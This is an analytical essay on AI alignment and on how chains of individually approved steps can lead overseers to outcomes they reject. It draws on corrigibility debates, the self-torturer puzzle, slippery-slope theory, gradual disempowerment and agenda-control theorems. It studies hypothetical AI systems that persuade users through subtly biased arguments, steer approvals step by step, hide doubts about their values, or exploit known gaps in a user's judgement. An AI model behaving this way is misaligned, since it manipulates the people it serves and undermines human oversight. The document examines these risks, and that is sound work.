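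Armstrong's intuition is that any definition of alignment will probably fail to carry over from one system to the next, carry over only because it already contains a full account of human values, or carry over but be too narrow to produce a good outcome. He thinks it less likely that passing alignment from system to system helps, and even then he expects people to need only a round or two. A commenter replied that the early systems don't need to maximise anything. They could account for their uncertainty about how best to help, consult people and defer to them, and improve over many rounds before they had anything like a complete account of human values. This alternative is coherent, but it relies on people giving the systems good answers.

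### An honest AI with a slight bias

Dai doubts that people would give good answers even to an AI that never deceived them. In the comments on Armstrong's essay, he imagines an AI telling Christiano that he doesn't currently value X but, according to its best understanding of moral philosophy, probably should. The AI adds that the question will soon matter and offers to schedule a time to discuss the main arguments for and against.

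The AI is completely honest, but its grasp of moral philosophy is slightly biased, so it gives some kinds of argument too much weight and others too little. It also tries to make the arguments as easy to understand as it can, which has the side effect of making them very convincing. Christiano can ask as many questions as he likes and get an honest answer to each, but he finds nothing wrong and ends up convinced of a false moral view. Dai thinks the same could happen with a factual belief or a plan of action.

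Christiano's test for manipulation doesn't catch this, because the AI is trying to do what it claims. Even a small bias can have a large effect. Suppose the AI presents twenty arguments, each of which seems to multiply the odds of X by 1.2 when it should leave them unchanged. Someone who starts out 10% confident in X and treats the arguments as independent evidence will end up about 81% confident.

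Dai then asks which version of the user the AI should be corrigible to, a question Armstrong had raised with the example of the senile billionaire. If it is the original user, there seems to be no basin of attraction, because once the user has accepted the false X, nothing pushes the AI back towards the original belief. If it is the current user, the basin may exist, but it moves, and the AI can influence where it moves.

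Christiano chose the current user because only that version allows for a basin. He accepted that the AI, the user or anything else in the world could move it. He wants the AI to change the user's values only in ways the user wants, so that people are no worse off than with ordinary reflection. Somebody who has to answer a moral question in a hurry may get it wrong with or without an AI. An AI could understand this as well as a person, and so be careful about irreversible commitments and value drift.

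Dai answered that an AI could also make small errors about how the user wants their values to change, and that these could compound with no obvious basin to correct them. Many users have only a vague idea of what changes they want, so the AI's own tendencies would largely determine the result, which could be far from where ordinary reflection would have led. The billionaire in the charity case would be in this position if he were vague about how his values should develop as well as about charities. Dai was not confident that caution would solve the problem, since being conservative about values might not work out well while other kinds of intellectual progress were moving very fast.

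He also said he wanted an AI that is as competent in moral philosophy as it is in science and persuasion, or preferably more so, to give a margin of safety. He rejected the suggestion that this meant asking for an AI that never makes moral errors. The comparison seems right, because an AI that is mediocre at ethics could do a lot of damage with a bad argument if it is brilliant at persuasion, but does little if it is mediocre at persuasion too.

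By the end, Dai and Christiano agreed that some open questions are separate from making an AI corrigible, and that people should list them explicitly. Dai listed three: how to protect people from value drift caused by AI, what an AI should do when the user hardly knows how they want their values to change, and how to make an AI competent at helping with moral questions. But Christiano considered these significantly lower priorities than corrigibility. He saw moral competence as part of a more general problem, that AI may improve faster at tasks with rapid feedback than at tasks without it.

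Christiano then asked whether value drift from AI is much more serious than drift from other technology. Dai replied that once superintelligent AIs exist, they will probably mediate almost all interactions between people, a bigger change than any earlier one in communications. Christiano granted that the total effect could be larger than that of past changes, but said an aligned AI would be trying to minimise the disruption. He found it plausible that AI will cause less unendorsed change in people's values than new kinds of jobs, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and declining religion have caused over a few centuries.

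If he is right, AI would not introduce a new problem. But the comparison doesn't show that the old problem was harmless. A devout farmer of 1700 might well disavow much of modern life. Christiano sees a downside to such drift even when the new values are good, because people lose the chance to let their values develop in the way they would most endorse.

### When the overseer is already wrong

Dai's later post, *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, applies Christiano's reasoning about distorted preferences to the overseer. Dai points out that if people can be wrong about what they value, overseers may have a distorted version of their true preferences. They may give too much weight to a religion or ideology of their time, prefer advisers who agree with them, or not want to hear arguments against their moral beliefs. A corrigible AI could learn these distorted preferences perfectly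 and so preserve them. For the outcome to be good, there would also have to be a basin of attraction around the overseer's true values.

One commenter thought such a basin probably existed for people who are careful enough. The commenter reasoned that it is harder to be mistaken about broad principles of learning and thinking than about particular values, and that good principles help people find their other mistakes. Dai asked how likely humanity was to be careful enough when, by his generous estimate, three people were working full-time on the relevant questions.

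Another comment was that corrigibility at least reduces the risk of locking in the wrong preferences, whereas an AI that learns human values and acts on them may lock in its best guess. Dai disagreed, saying that an overseer with bad ideas about how to revise their values could lock in the wrong ones through a corrigible AI too. He added that developers might be able to examine what a value-learning AI had learned and see that it wasn't safe.

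Dai had already discussed the alternatives in the comments on Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), an essay arguing that a superintelligent AI doesn't have to pursue a goal. Dai worried that methods which keep a person in the loop are subject to that person's weaknesses, including value drift and openness to manipulation. Shah replied that any goal given to an AI also has to come from people. Dai suggested taking the goal from idealised people instead. When Shah asked why real people couldn't defer to their idealised selves if they thought that was better, Dai answered that something might corrupt them before they had the option. Shah accepted that an AI with the goal of deferring to idealised people could avoid this, and that it was unclear whether an AI without a goal could. Overall, Dai considered the two approaches about equally unpromising.

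Making an AI a better philosopher may also conflict with making it deferential. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025), Dai suggests that an aligned AI may have to suppress philosophical reasoning that raises doubts about its values. It might even conclude that being certain of its values is a mistake, and hide that conclusion. He sees a similar conflict between philosophical competence and corrigibility.

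### The superintelligent messiah

A critic of Christiano's on LessWrong compares a corrigible superintelligence to a messiah so wise and charismatic that people gladly follow him. The messiah wants to help, listens to criticism, is open about his plans and never forces anyone to do anything. He seems to meet every requirement of corrigibility, but if he thought his followers should drink cyanide, they might do it.

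The critic doesn't expect a corrigible AI to lead people to mass suicide. In the critic's story, the AI ends global conflict, cures disease and makes it possible to upload human minds into a virtual world. Some people resist at first, but most of them join when they see that their uploaded friends are living much richer lives. The uploaded people ask the AI to make their world wonderful, and after a few years they all choose to spend eternity in blissful calm.

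Back on Earth, the last moral philosopher asks whether the AI could do something about the suffering of wild animals. The AI replies that the uploaded people would have cared if they had reflected on it, but they never did, and now they would strongly disapprove of any interruption. They had approved every stage, and the AI hadn't foreseen where the stages would lead.

One reader replied that corrigibility would still help a lot. A corrigible messiah who poisoned a few followers would stop as soon as people found out and told him to, and he would have little reason to hide his actions, since he believed he was helping. The critic accepted this and agreed that a corrigible AI would probably not kill everyone. But stopping an AI depends on somebody seeing harm and wanting it to end, and in the story the only person who objects is the philosopher, whose views no longer count for much. The reader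 agreed that people with a very powerful tool could get stuck in a poor state because they hadn't thought enough about their values. The critic withdrew a claim that such an AI would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men. They also came to think that limiting an AI's power was a more promising protection than they had assumed.

Christiano objected that the story has little to do with AI. If the system chooses its actions in order to influence people, corrigibility rules it out. If it doesn't, the same story could be about a civilisation that never builds AI but gradually acquires new technology and becomes more intelligent. He also asked why people with enhanced minds and much more time to think would choose so much worse than people today. The critic answered that they might start with poor judgement about values, or lose good judgement along the way.

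The line between influencing people and helping them may also be less clear than Christiano's objection requires. In another commenter's example, a man asks his AI to help him survive, and it converts him to a religion because a church would give him a support group. The overseer regards this as education, or mistakenly thinks the man would see it that way. The AI is trying to influence him, but only to do what he asked, and nobody involved recognises it as manipulation.

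Christiano does see a risk that AI will speed up other kinds of progress more than it speeds up deliberation, as happens in the story, and he thinks this needs a separate solution from alignment. A commenter doubted that the two problems could stay separate, because a method such as iterated amplification might itself make some kinds of thinking much easier to speed up than others. Developers would then have to solve both problems at once, unless they had an independent way to speed up deliberation enough to overcome the imbalance.

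## Steps approved one by one and rejected as a whole

Armstrong and Dai both rely on the overseer's values being unsettled or open to influence. A short argument suggests that somebody with settled values, whom nobody deceives, would be safe. Suppose that she can put a value $u$ on every state, that $u$ never changes, and that she approves a step only if it leads to a better state. Then after $n$ steps

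$$u(s_n) > u(s_{n-1}) > \cdots > u(s_1) > u(s_0)$$

and the end is better than the start. Like a walker who only ever goes uphill, she may finish on a low hill when there was a higher one nearby, but she won't wish that she had stayed where she was.

But besides steady values, this argument requires that her preferences fit on a single scale, that she judge every step correctly, and that she be the only one deciding. Each of these conditions can fail without anyone lying to her or changing what she cares about.

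### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn challenged the first condition in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). In his thought experiment, a person wears a device that passes an electric current through the body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000 (agony), and the wearer can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week the wearer may try out all the settings, then has to return to the current one and decide whether to move up by one for a large payment. After moving up, the wearer can never permanently return to a lower setting.

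Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, set the payment at $100,000. Each week, the next setting feels the same as the current one and pays another $100,000, so refusing seems irrational. Eventually the wearer has $100 million and unbearable pain, and would gladly give back all the money to be poor and comfortable again.

Let $n$ stand for living at setting $n$ with the money earned so far, and let $\succ$ mean "is preferred to". The self-torturer's preferences are then

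$$1 \succ 0, \quad 2 \succ 1, \quad \ldots, \quad 1000 \succ 999, \quad \text{but} \quad 0 \succ 1000$$

No value function fits these preferences, because $u(1000)$ would have to be both higher and lower than $u(0)$. The uphill argument therefore can't begin.

The standpoint problem that complicated Alice's case hardly arises here. The self-torturer would never have chosen setting 1,000 at the start, hates it at the end, and seems unlikely to endorse it on further reflection. The self-torturer also knew all along what the device did. If sane people can have such preferences, a person can approve every step and still disavow the outcome from every standpoint.

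Quinn thought that most people have them. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes him pointing out that one more bite of food gives pleasure without visibly changing anyone's figure, but that very many bites do change it. He suggests that smoking and idleness may work the same way.

### Whether one of the steps is a mistake

Defenders of standard decision theory look for a faulty step, because if the whole bargain is bad and its value is the sum of the values of its steps, at least one of the thousand steps must be bad.

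Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, try to show how the wearer could find it. As Tenenbaum and Raffman describe their proposal, she first tries the settings in various orders and describes each one as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. She then gets a report of how often she used each description for each setting. Since the bottom and top settings feel very different, the frequencies have to change somewhere in between. If she calls one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next one 4%, she should treat this as evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more on average, even though she can't feel the difference on any one occasion. She can then weigh the extra pain against the money, and at some setting the money stops being worth it.

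Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about how she feels now, not about how she would describe the same setting on another day. They also give a case in which better measurement would reveal nothing. Suppose each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, smoking twenty a day for 27 years would bring it to about 86%. The smoker knows the odds from the start, and every cigarette offers the same pleasure for the same risk. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that, on the standard theory, a smoker with stable preferences must therefore accept every cigarette or none. But they think it can also be rational to smoke a few and then quit.

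Approving an AI's actions can have this structure too. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing serious damage, someone who approves 5,000 accepts a total risk of about 39%. A defender of the standard theory would say anyone who finds 39% too high for the convenience of 5,000 actions should also find 0.01% too high for the convenience of one. The arithmetic supports this view, but people don't think about single choices that way.

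Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, who has chronic back pain. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make the pain worse by an amount he can't detect, and he trusts them not to offer another. Refusing seems absurd, even if his pain matches a setting at which the self-torturer ought to have stopped. Tenenbaum and Raffman therefore want a theory that lets a person take any one of the steps in isolation but requires her to stop somewhere in the series. The standard theory can't do this, because it treats a step the same way whether it is offered alone or as part of a series.

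Quinn's own answer, resolute choice, was that the wearer should pick a reasonable stopping point in advance, say setting 25, and keep to it. This means she should sometimes not take the option she currently prefers, since at setting 25 she will still prefer 26. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that she has a reason to resist, because she won't regret keeping to her plan, but if she breaks it she can expect to go all the way to 1,000 and regret it.

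Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why she should expect Bratman's prediction to come true. If she can stop at 25, she can stop at 26, where she would have another $100,000 and feel no different. They are right about a perfectly rational person, but real people who break one budget often break the next, so the prediction may be accurate for them. In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) considers both the plan-based answer and Tenenbaum and Raffman's answer incomplete.

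Tenenbaum and Raffman base their answer on what they call vague projects, such as writing a book, which have no definite moment of completion. Suppose a writer puts down the newspaper and goes back to work, although she would rather read another article and one more wouldn't stop her from finishing the book. If she read on every time she preferred to, she would never finish it. The project requires her to write often enough overall, but not at any particular moment. It also permits her to write at a particular moment even if she would prefer to do something else.

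Someone who plans to buy milk on the way home and has passed six of the seven shops has to stop at the last one. A writer who keeps putting off a book has no such last chance, because no single minute decides whether the book gets finished.

On Tenenbaum and Raffman's view, the self-torturer has two vague projects: living a life relatively free of pain and making enough money. She is rational if she stops at any setting that serves both acceptably. If she goes to the top, the outcome is unacceptable and she has been irrational, even though each turn of the dial was reasonable. They therefore hold that a series of choices can be irrational without containing an irrational choice.

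Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, objects that the self-torturer puzzle may only restate the sorites, or paradox of the heap. If removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then removing grains one at a time eventually leaves a single grain that still counts as a heap. This paradox is not usually taken as a reason to revise decision theory. If the self-torturer's reasoning has the same flaw, whatever resolves the sorites should also resolve her puzzle. Tenenbaum and Raffman argued that her puzzle doesn't depend on the sorites, but Elson finds their argument ineffective.

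If Arntzenius and McCarthy are right, an auditor with good enough measurements could go through a log of approved steps and find the one that should have been refused. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, the auditor could examine every entry separately and find no mistake, because no single approval was a mistake. In either case, the puzzle applies only to steps that are hard to undo. Most edits to a document are easy to reverse, so an overseer who dislikes the result can go back. Sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file, like turning Quinn's dial, is hard to undo.

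### Slopes that need no change of values

The second and third conditions fail more often in politics than in thought experiments. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh studies how one decision, A, can make another, B, more likely, even when many supporters of A oppose B. He argues that this happens in many ways, several of which don't require anyone's values to change.

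One of his main cases, which also opens *Slippery Slope June* on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, is that gun registration could lead to gun confiscation. Without a register, confiscation might require searching houses at random, which many voters would reject as too expensive and intrusive. A register would show the police who owns guns and where, making confiscation less expensive and intrusive, so some of those voters may support it even though their values haven't changed. Volokh calls this a cost-lowering slope.

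The same mechanism can affect a person overseeing an AI system. Suppose a company connects an AI system to its accounts so that it can write a monthly report. The connection requires a security review and a week of an engineer's time. The company would not have gone to that effort just to let the system make payments, but once the connection exists, allowing payments takes only a change in the settings.

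Cost-lowering slopes are especially troublesome for groups. Suppose the daughter in the dinner example has to decide with her two brothers by majority vote. They can take the family to a plain restaurant, take the same eight people to the good restaurant with the large room, or fill that room for a banquet. They rank the options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
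| Daughter | Large room, family only | Plain restaurant | Banquet |
| Older brother | Plain restaurant | Banquet | Large room, family only |
| Younger brother | Banquet | Large room, family only | Plain restaurant |

The older brother wants a quiet meal, but he would rather have a banquet than seat eight people in a half-empty hall. The assistant first suggests the large room instead of the plain restaurant, and the daughter and younger brother approve. It then suggests inviting the colleagues, and both brothers approve. They end up with a banquet, although two of the three would have preferred the plain restaurant. Nobody's preferences changed, yet the daughter helped bring about her own last choice. Volokh calls preferences like the older brother's multi-peaked, because he likes both ends of the range better than the middle.

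People can also abandon a middle position because it is too much trouble to maintain. *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, also on The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the example of American obscenity law. The Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity seemed hard to apply. Telling an AI assistant to "ask me about anything important" has a similar weakness, because somebody has to decide what counts as important, and a tired user may find it easier to let the assistant do everything.

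Volokh also describes slippery slopes that depend on people's tolerance for small changes. People have limited attention and tend to save it for proposals that look large. Suppose the daughter never questions a rise of less than 5% in the cost of the dinner. If the assistant proposes twenty improvements that each add 4%, she will approve them all with little thought, and a £400 meal will cost about £876.

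Some of Volokh's other mechanisms do change attitudes. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, another part of the series, he describes an "is-ought heuristic": people infer from a law's existence that the reasons behind it are probably sound, and may then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. He also quotes Charles Krauthammer, a columnist who favoured a total ban on guns and defended a ban on assault weapons as a way to "desensitize the public". If a law has this effect, the voters who approve the next one no longer judge it as they would have at the start, and it is again unclear whether their earlier or later judgment should count.

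Observers can find it hard to tell which kind of slope people are on. One test is to ask whether those people would still support confiscation if the register disappeared. People who support it only because the register made it easier would stop, while people whose attitudes have changed would want to rebuild the register.

### The option nobody asked about

In the 1950s, Ithaca, New York, had a passenger railway that ran in all weather. It was slow and uncomfortable, so people often drove, flew or took a bus instead. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts that the railway lost too much revenue to continue and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of its passengers.

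Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, used the case in a 1966 article to explain what he called the tyranny of small decisions. Each traveller decided only how to make one trip, and reasonably assumed the train would still be there next time. The railway had to make one large decision based on all those trips. Nobody asked the travellers whether they wanted Ithaca to have a train. Kahn thought consumers can lose out this way because each of their choices covers so little.

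He suggested asking how much people would have pledged each year just to keep the service available. Suppose the line loses $200,000 a year and 10,000 residents would each pay $30 a year to know they could catch a train in a snowstorm. Their $300,000 would more than cover the loss, but ticket sales don't measure the value people place on having a train they seldom take.

*Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) applies the idea to ecology. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half of the coastal marshland in Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared as people converted hundreds of small tracts to other uses. Nobody planned this, and Odum thinks the public would probably have voted for preservation. In the Florida Everglades, people added one canal, road, well or retirement village at a time. Together these reduced the flow of water and made droughts and fires worse.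 Odum couldn't see how to reverse the damage.

The evidence that people disavowed the outcome is the weakest part of both cases. Kahn relied on introspection for his belief that the pledges would have exceeded the fares, and Odum cites no poll. Passengers can be sorry to lose a train without being willing to pay for it. Even so, both cases explain how an option can disappear before anyone has decided whether to keep it.

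This can also happen to one person. A programmer might approve an AI assistant's changes to her code one at a time, each correct and useful. After six months she has a program that works but that she no longer understands well enough to repair by herself. She might have been willing to work much more slowly to keep that understanding, but no single change threatened it. The banquet is a milder example, since the daughter never had the chance to compare it with a small restaurant.

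### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that many reasonable decisions to hand work over to AI could leave humanity with no real influence over its future. The scenario requires neither a sudden leap in AI capabilities nor an AI that plots to take power.

They begin by explaining why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People exercise some control deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But much of their influence comes from being needed. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and people can spend mainly because employers pay them to work. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century. Similarly, a state that depends on taxing its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and represented.

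If AI can do most of this work more cheaply, the reason weakens. A firm that insists on human oversight of its investments and suppliers may lose to one that doesn't. Workers have less reason to learn skills that AI will soon replace, which makes those workers easier to replace. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to please its citizens. Firms that grow rich from AI can also spend their money on shaping laws and public opinion in favour of more AI, so when people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to keep it in the others.

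Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people remain prosperous, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people can't compete with AI systems for land, energy and raw materials, and struggle to meet their basic needs. Almost anyone would disavow absolute disempowerment, but some people might happily accept the relative kind in exchange for comfort.

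One objection is that new technology has usually made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines replaced narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. Calculators took over arithmetic, for example, but people still had to apply it. AI may be able to do the complex work too. This is a good reason not to rely on history alone, but their whole argument then depends on AI replacing human work almost completely.

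Another objection is that people would notice and stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the systems people would use to stop it, such as governments and the media, would be under the same pressure. But that pressure doesn't always succeed. Governments have taxed and regulated rich industries before, and voters would have a strong interest in acting while they still could. The argument shows how people could gradually lose influence, but not how fast this would happen or how likely people are to fail to respond.

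Kulveit and colleagues maintain that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't sufficient to solve the problem. Systems that do what people want could warn their users and help them to organise, but a firm whose AI faithfully carried out its wishes would still have to keep up with its competitors.

### What would stop each series

Foresight can prevent some of these outcomes without anyone having to change what they value. If the daughter had foreseen the second vote, she would have voted for the plain restaurant in the first, and it would have won with her older brother's support. The company could have weighed the risk of automated payments before connecting the AI system to its accounts.

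Small changes are easier to catch when a person compares each new figure with the original one. The daughter wouldn't need to predict any of the twenty price rises. If she measured her 5% limit from the original £400 instead of the latest price, the second rise would take the price past it, because the first two rises add 8.2% in total.

In Tenenbaum and Raffman's variation on Quinn's puzzle, the amnesiac self-torturer forgets each turn of the dial, believes his pain comes from an accident, and doesn't expect another offer. He is always in Barry's position, so he can reach agony without seeming irrational at any point. Someone who approves one action in a long task without seeing the earlier ones is in much the same position. If the amnesiac regained his memory and knew about the future offers, he would be an ordinary self-torturer, who still has to work out when to stop.

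The ordinary self-torturer already knows what awaits her at the top setting and how she reached her present one. She still needs a judgement about the whole series, from either a plan or a project, that can override her preference for the next step.

A traveller in Ithaca who foresaw the railway's closure would still have had reason to fly, since one train fare wouldn't have saved the line. The delegations that Kulveit and colleagues describe can have the same structure. Suppose each of ten firms gains 5 by removing human oversight, but each removal makes all ten firms lose 1 each. A firm then gains 4 by removing its own oversight, whatever the others do. If all ten do it, each ends up 5 worse off than before, yet every manager could foresee this and still approve the change.

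The managers would need a way to decide for all ten firms at once, such as a binding agreement or a law. Even a body with the power to make such decisions may not use it. Odum noted that the agencies best placed to protect the environment as a whole often got caught up in their own bureaucracy and left the decisions to lower levels by default.

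## How large the set of reachable outcomes is

In the simplest case, a person has one fixed scale and misjudges no steps, so by the uphill argument her reachable set contains nothing worse than her starting point. But one good step may still rule out a better one. In an invented version of the dinner, the daughter starts with nothing booked, which she values at 0. She values a deposit on the large room at 3 and a provisional table at a small restaurant at 1, so she would approve either. The large room can lead to an evening worth 4 at most, and the small restaurant to one worth 10. If the assistant happens to suggest the large room first and the deposit isn't refundable, she ends up at 4.

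She could avoid this by valuing each state at the best outcome still open from it. The start would then be worth 10, and she would refuse to pay the deposit because it leaves her with 4. But she would have to know what else the assistant might suggest, and someone looking at a single suggestion usually doesn't know that.

### Hidden losses

Now let her make small mistakes. She has the same fixed scale, but she may overrate each step by up to $e$. After $n$ approved steps, the most she can have lost is $n$ times $e$:

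$$u(s_n) \ge u(s_0) - ne$$

Losses compound when each is a share of what remains. An AI system might manage a woman's savings and ask her to approve every trade. Each trade looks harmless but costs her 0.5% of her remaining savings in charges she doesn't notice. After 200 trades she has $0.995^{200}$, or about 37%, of her money. If she began with £100,000, she has lost about £63,000, though no single trade cost her more than £500.

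For this to happen, all 200 mistakes have to go in the same direction. If she overrates trades by 0.5% as often as she underrates them, most of the errors cancel, and she typically ends up about 7% away from what she expected.

An assistant that knows where her judgement fails can do far more damage than one that doesn't. Suppose that half of all possible trades would raise her savings by 1% and half would lower them by 1%, and that she misjudges one in ten of each kind. Out of 200 trades suggested at random, she would approve about 90 good ones and 10 bad ones, and her savings would grow to about 2.2 times their original size. A hostile assistant could offer her only the bad trades that she will misjudge. After a hundred of those, she would have about 37% of her savings left, even though she is as careful as before. The bound of $n$ times $e$ is therefore a fair guide to what steering could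 do, but a poor estimate of what would happen without it.

### Better in two ways out of three

People don't always put everything on one scale. Suppose the daughter scores each plan for the dinner on food, price and quiet, with higher scores for lower prices, and approves any change that improves two of the three. She reads every score correctly. The assistant then makes three suggestions:

| | Food | Price | Quiet | Total |
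|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting plan | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| After the first change | 6 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| After the second | 7 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| After the third | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

She approves every change because each one raises two scores by 1, though it lowers the third by 3. The final plan scores lower than the original on all three. Three more such changes would lower each score to 3, and further rounds would keep lowering them. If she had added up the scores, she would have refused the first change, which lowers the total from 15 to 14.

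Larger changes can get her there faster. The sequence (5,5,5), (0,6,6), (1,1,7), (2,2,2) also passes her test at every step. If the scores have no upper or lower limit, three approved steps are enough to get from any combination to any other. The assistant lowers a different score each time, so by the last step she is comparing the new plan with scores that are already very low.

Yet a careless assistant would probably leave her better off. If each suggestion raises or lowers each score by 1 at random, the ones she approves add 1.5 to the total on average. This depends on losses being about as large as gains. If gains are still 1 but losses are 3, the average is zero. Suggestions that improve everything may also run out, since a good assistant finds those early. After that, every change she approves is a trade-off, and losses above 2 make her steadily worse off.

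### Leading a committee anywhere

The daughter in this example decides as if her three considerations were committee members voting by majority. The political scientist Richard McKelvey studied real committees in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). In his model, possible decisions are points in a space of two or more dimensions, which for a dinner could be its size and cost. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever proposal is closer to it. McKelvey proved that unless some point can't be beaten by any other, whoever controls the agenda can get from any decision to any other through a series of majority votes, even to one that every voter likes less than the starting point.

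An unbeaten point rarely exists. A median line is a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side of it, and a point is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. If three siblings' ideal points lie in a row, the middle sibling's ideal is unbeaten. If one of the ideal points moves slightly out of line, so that the three form a thin triangle, there is no longer an unbeaten point.

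*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended the result to preferences that don't depend on distance. The result holds if preferences are continuous and no two voters agree exactly about all small changes in any area.

However, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that the person who sets the agenda has to know everyone's preferences and may need an unlimited number of proposals that can differ by any amount. The voters also have to judge each pair of proposals on its merits, without considering later votes, and notice even slight differences between them.

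Feld and his co-authors also calculate how far each vote can go. They use a circle called the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its centre is roughly the middle of the committee's opinion, and its radius $r$ measures how far the committee is from having an unbeaten point. If the current decision is at distance $d$ from the centre, one vote can take it no further out than $d + 2r$, and $k$ votes no further than

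$$d + 2kr$$

A committee with a yolk of radius 1 that starts at the centre therefore needs at least 15 votes to reach a decision 30 units away. Proposals can get close to this limit only by swinging from one side of the space to the other, further each time, and voters would easily notice that.

Outward movement is much slower when each proposal can make only a small change. Suppose $r$ is 1 and no proposal may differ from the current decision by more than 6. One vote can then move the committee outward by at most about 0.6 at distance 10, and by only about 0.2 at distance 30. By Feld and colleagues' figures, getting from 10 to 30 would take more than sixty votes, and coming back would take four. They also expect the yolk to be small in most committees, especially large ones.

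This seems to contradict the usual worry about gradual change, that people accept in small steps what they would refuse in one. But each of these voters has an ideal point, so the committee's choices tend to return to a centre. The dinner example has no centre, because a higher score for food, price or quiet is always better. If the assistant made every change a tenth as large, the plan would get worse just as surely, but in ten times as many steps.

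### Foresight and chance

Voters who know the whole agenda can protect themselves by working backwards from the last vote. In 1980, Nicholas Miller suggested that such voters would greatly reduce an agenda setter's power, and Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast later proved a version of this. Decision A covers decision B if A beats B and everything B beats, and at least ties with everything B ties with. The uncovered set contains the decisions that no other decision covers.

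The setter needs a stepping stone to get farsighted voters from the status quo to a distant decision. This is a proposal that beats the status quo but loses to the distant decision. If the status quo covers the distant decision, no stepping stone exists, because the status quo beats everything that the distant decision beats. The setter can therefore reach only decisions that the status quo doesn't cover. According to Feld and colleagues, these all lie within $d + 4r$ of the centre, however many votes there are.

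Some parliaments require the status quo to be in the final vote, which is even more restrictive because the winner must then beat the status quo directly. If the daughter had compared her original plan with the final one, she would have kept the original, because the final plan is worse on all three counts.

An AI assistant that suggests one step at a time is in a stronger position than a setter who announces the agenda in advance, because it can wait for each answer before deciding what to suggest next. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that a setter who adapts in this way gets their favourite outcome in every equilibrium, wherever the process begins, even though the voters are farsighted and the setter can't make binding promises about later proposals. The result requires a condition on preferences that holds in spatial models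 like McKelvey's and in problems about dividing something up. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that the reassuring results about farsighted voters assume one simple type of agenda, and that setters have more influence under the types legislatures use, even when everyone votes strategically. Foresight therefore seems to protect people mainly when they can see the whole plan before they approve the first part.

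Ali and colleagues' setter knows what outcome to aim for. In *Limiting Distributions for Continuous State Markov Voting Models* (1984), John Ferejohn, McKelvey and Edward Packel studied voting without a setter, where each new proposal is drawn at random from those that would beat the current decision. They found that if the yolk is small, the decisions are near the centre most of the time. This is because when the current decision is far from the centre, the proposals that would beat it fill almost all of the disc around the centre whose edge passes through that decision. If every point in that disc is equally likely to be proposed, one vote reduces the distance from the centre by a third on average.

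So the same committee could end up almost anywhere, though in practice it would probably stay near the middle. McKelvey's theorem is good evidence that a well-informed agenda setter is dangerous, but it gives no reason to expect a committee to reach extreme decisions by accident.

### Whether one person is like a committee

McKelvey's theorem is about groups, and applying it to one person is only an analogy. Feld and Grofman (1990) develop this analogy in *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences*, suggesting that a person may have several perspectives, each with its own ideal point, and choose whichever of two options is closer to most of these ideals. The daughter might consider the dinner as a host, as the person paying and as someone who knows her father hates speeches.

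A person like this has her own version of the yolk, which Feld and Grofman call a shell. If its radius is $r$ and one option is more than $2r$ further from its centre than another, she always prefers the nearer option. Her choices can go in a circle, but only among options that are hard to rank. Three options at equal distances from one another can form a circle only if the middle of the group lies within $2r$ of her centre. Feld and Grofman compare this with tennis rankings, where nobody expects a circle in which the top player beats the fiftieth, the fiftieth beats the hundredth, and the hundredth beats the top player.

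Feld and Grofman expect most people's shells to be small. A small shell is less reassuring for a long series of approvals than for a single choice, because the formula for committees applies to the shell too. Unless the shell's radius is exactly zero, an assistant with unlimited suggestions could lead a person anywhere, though a small shell would make the series very long. Feld and Grofman also offer no evidence that people decide by an internal vote.

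The mathematician Kenneth May looked for circular preferences in *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954). He asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. Partner A was very intelligent, plain and well off, B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen of the students preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. In each pair, the partner they preferred was better in two of the three respects, as in the dinner example.

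Someone whose choices go in a circle can also be made worse off. If she would pay £10 for each swap, three swaps return her to where she started, £30 poorer. But 45 of May's students had consistent rankings, and none of the students was choosing a real partner.

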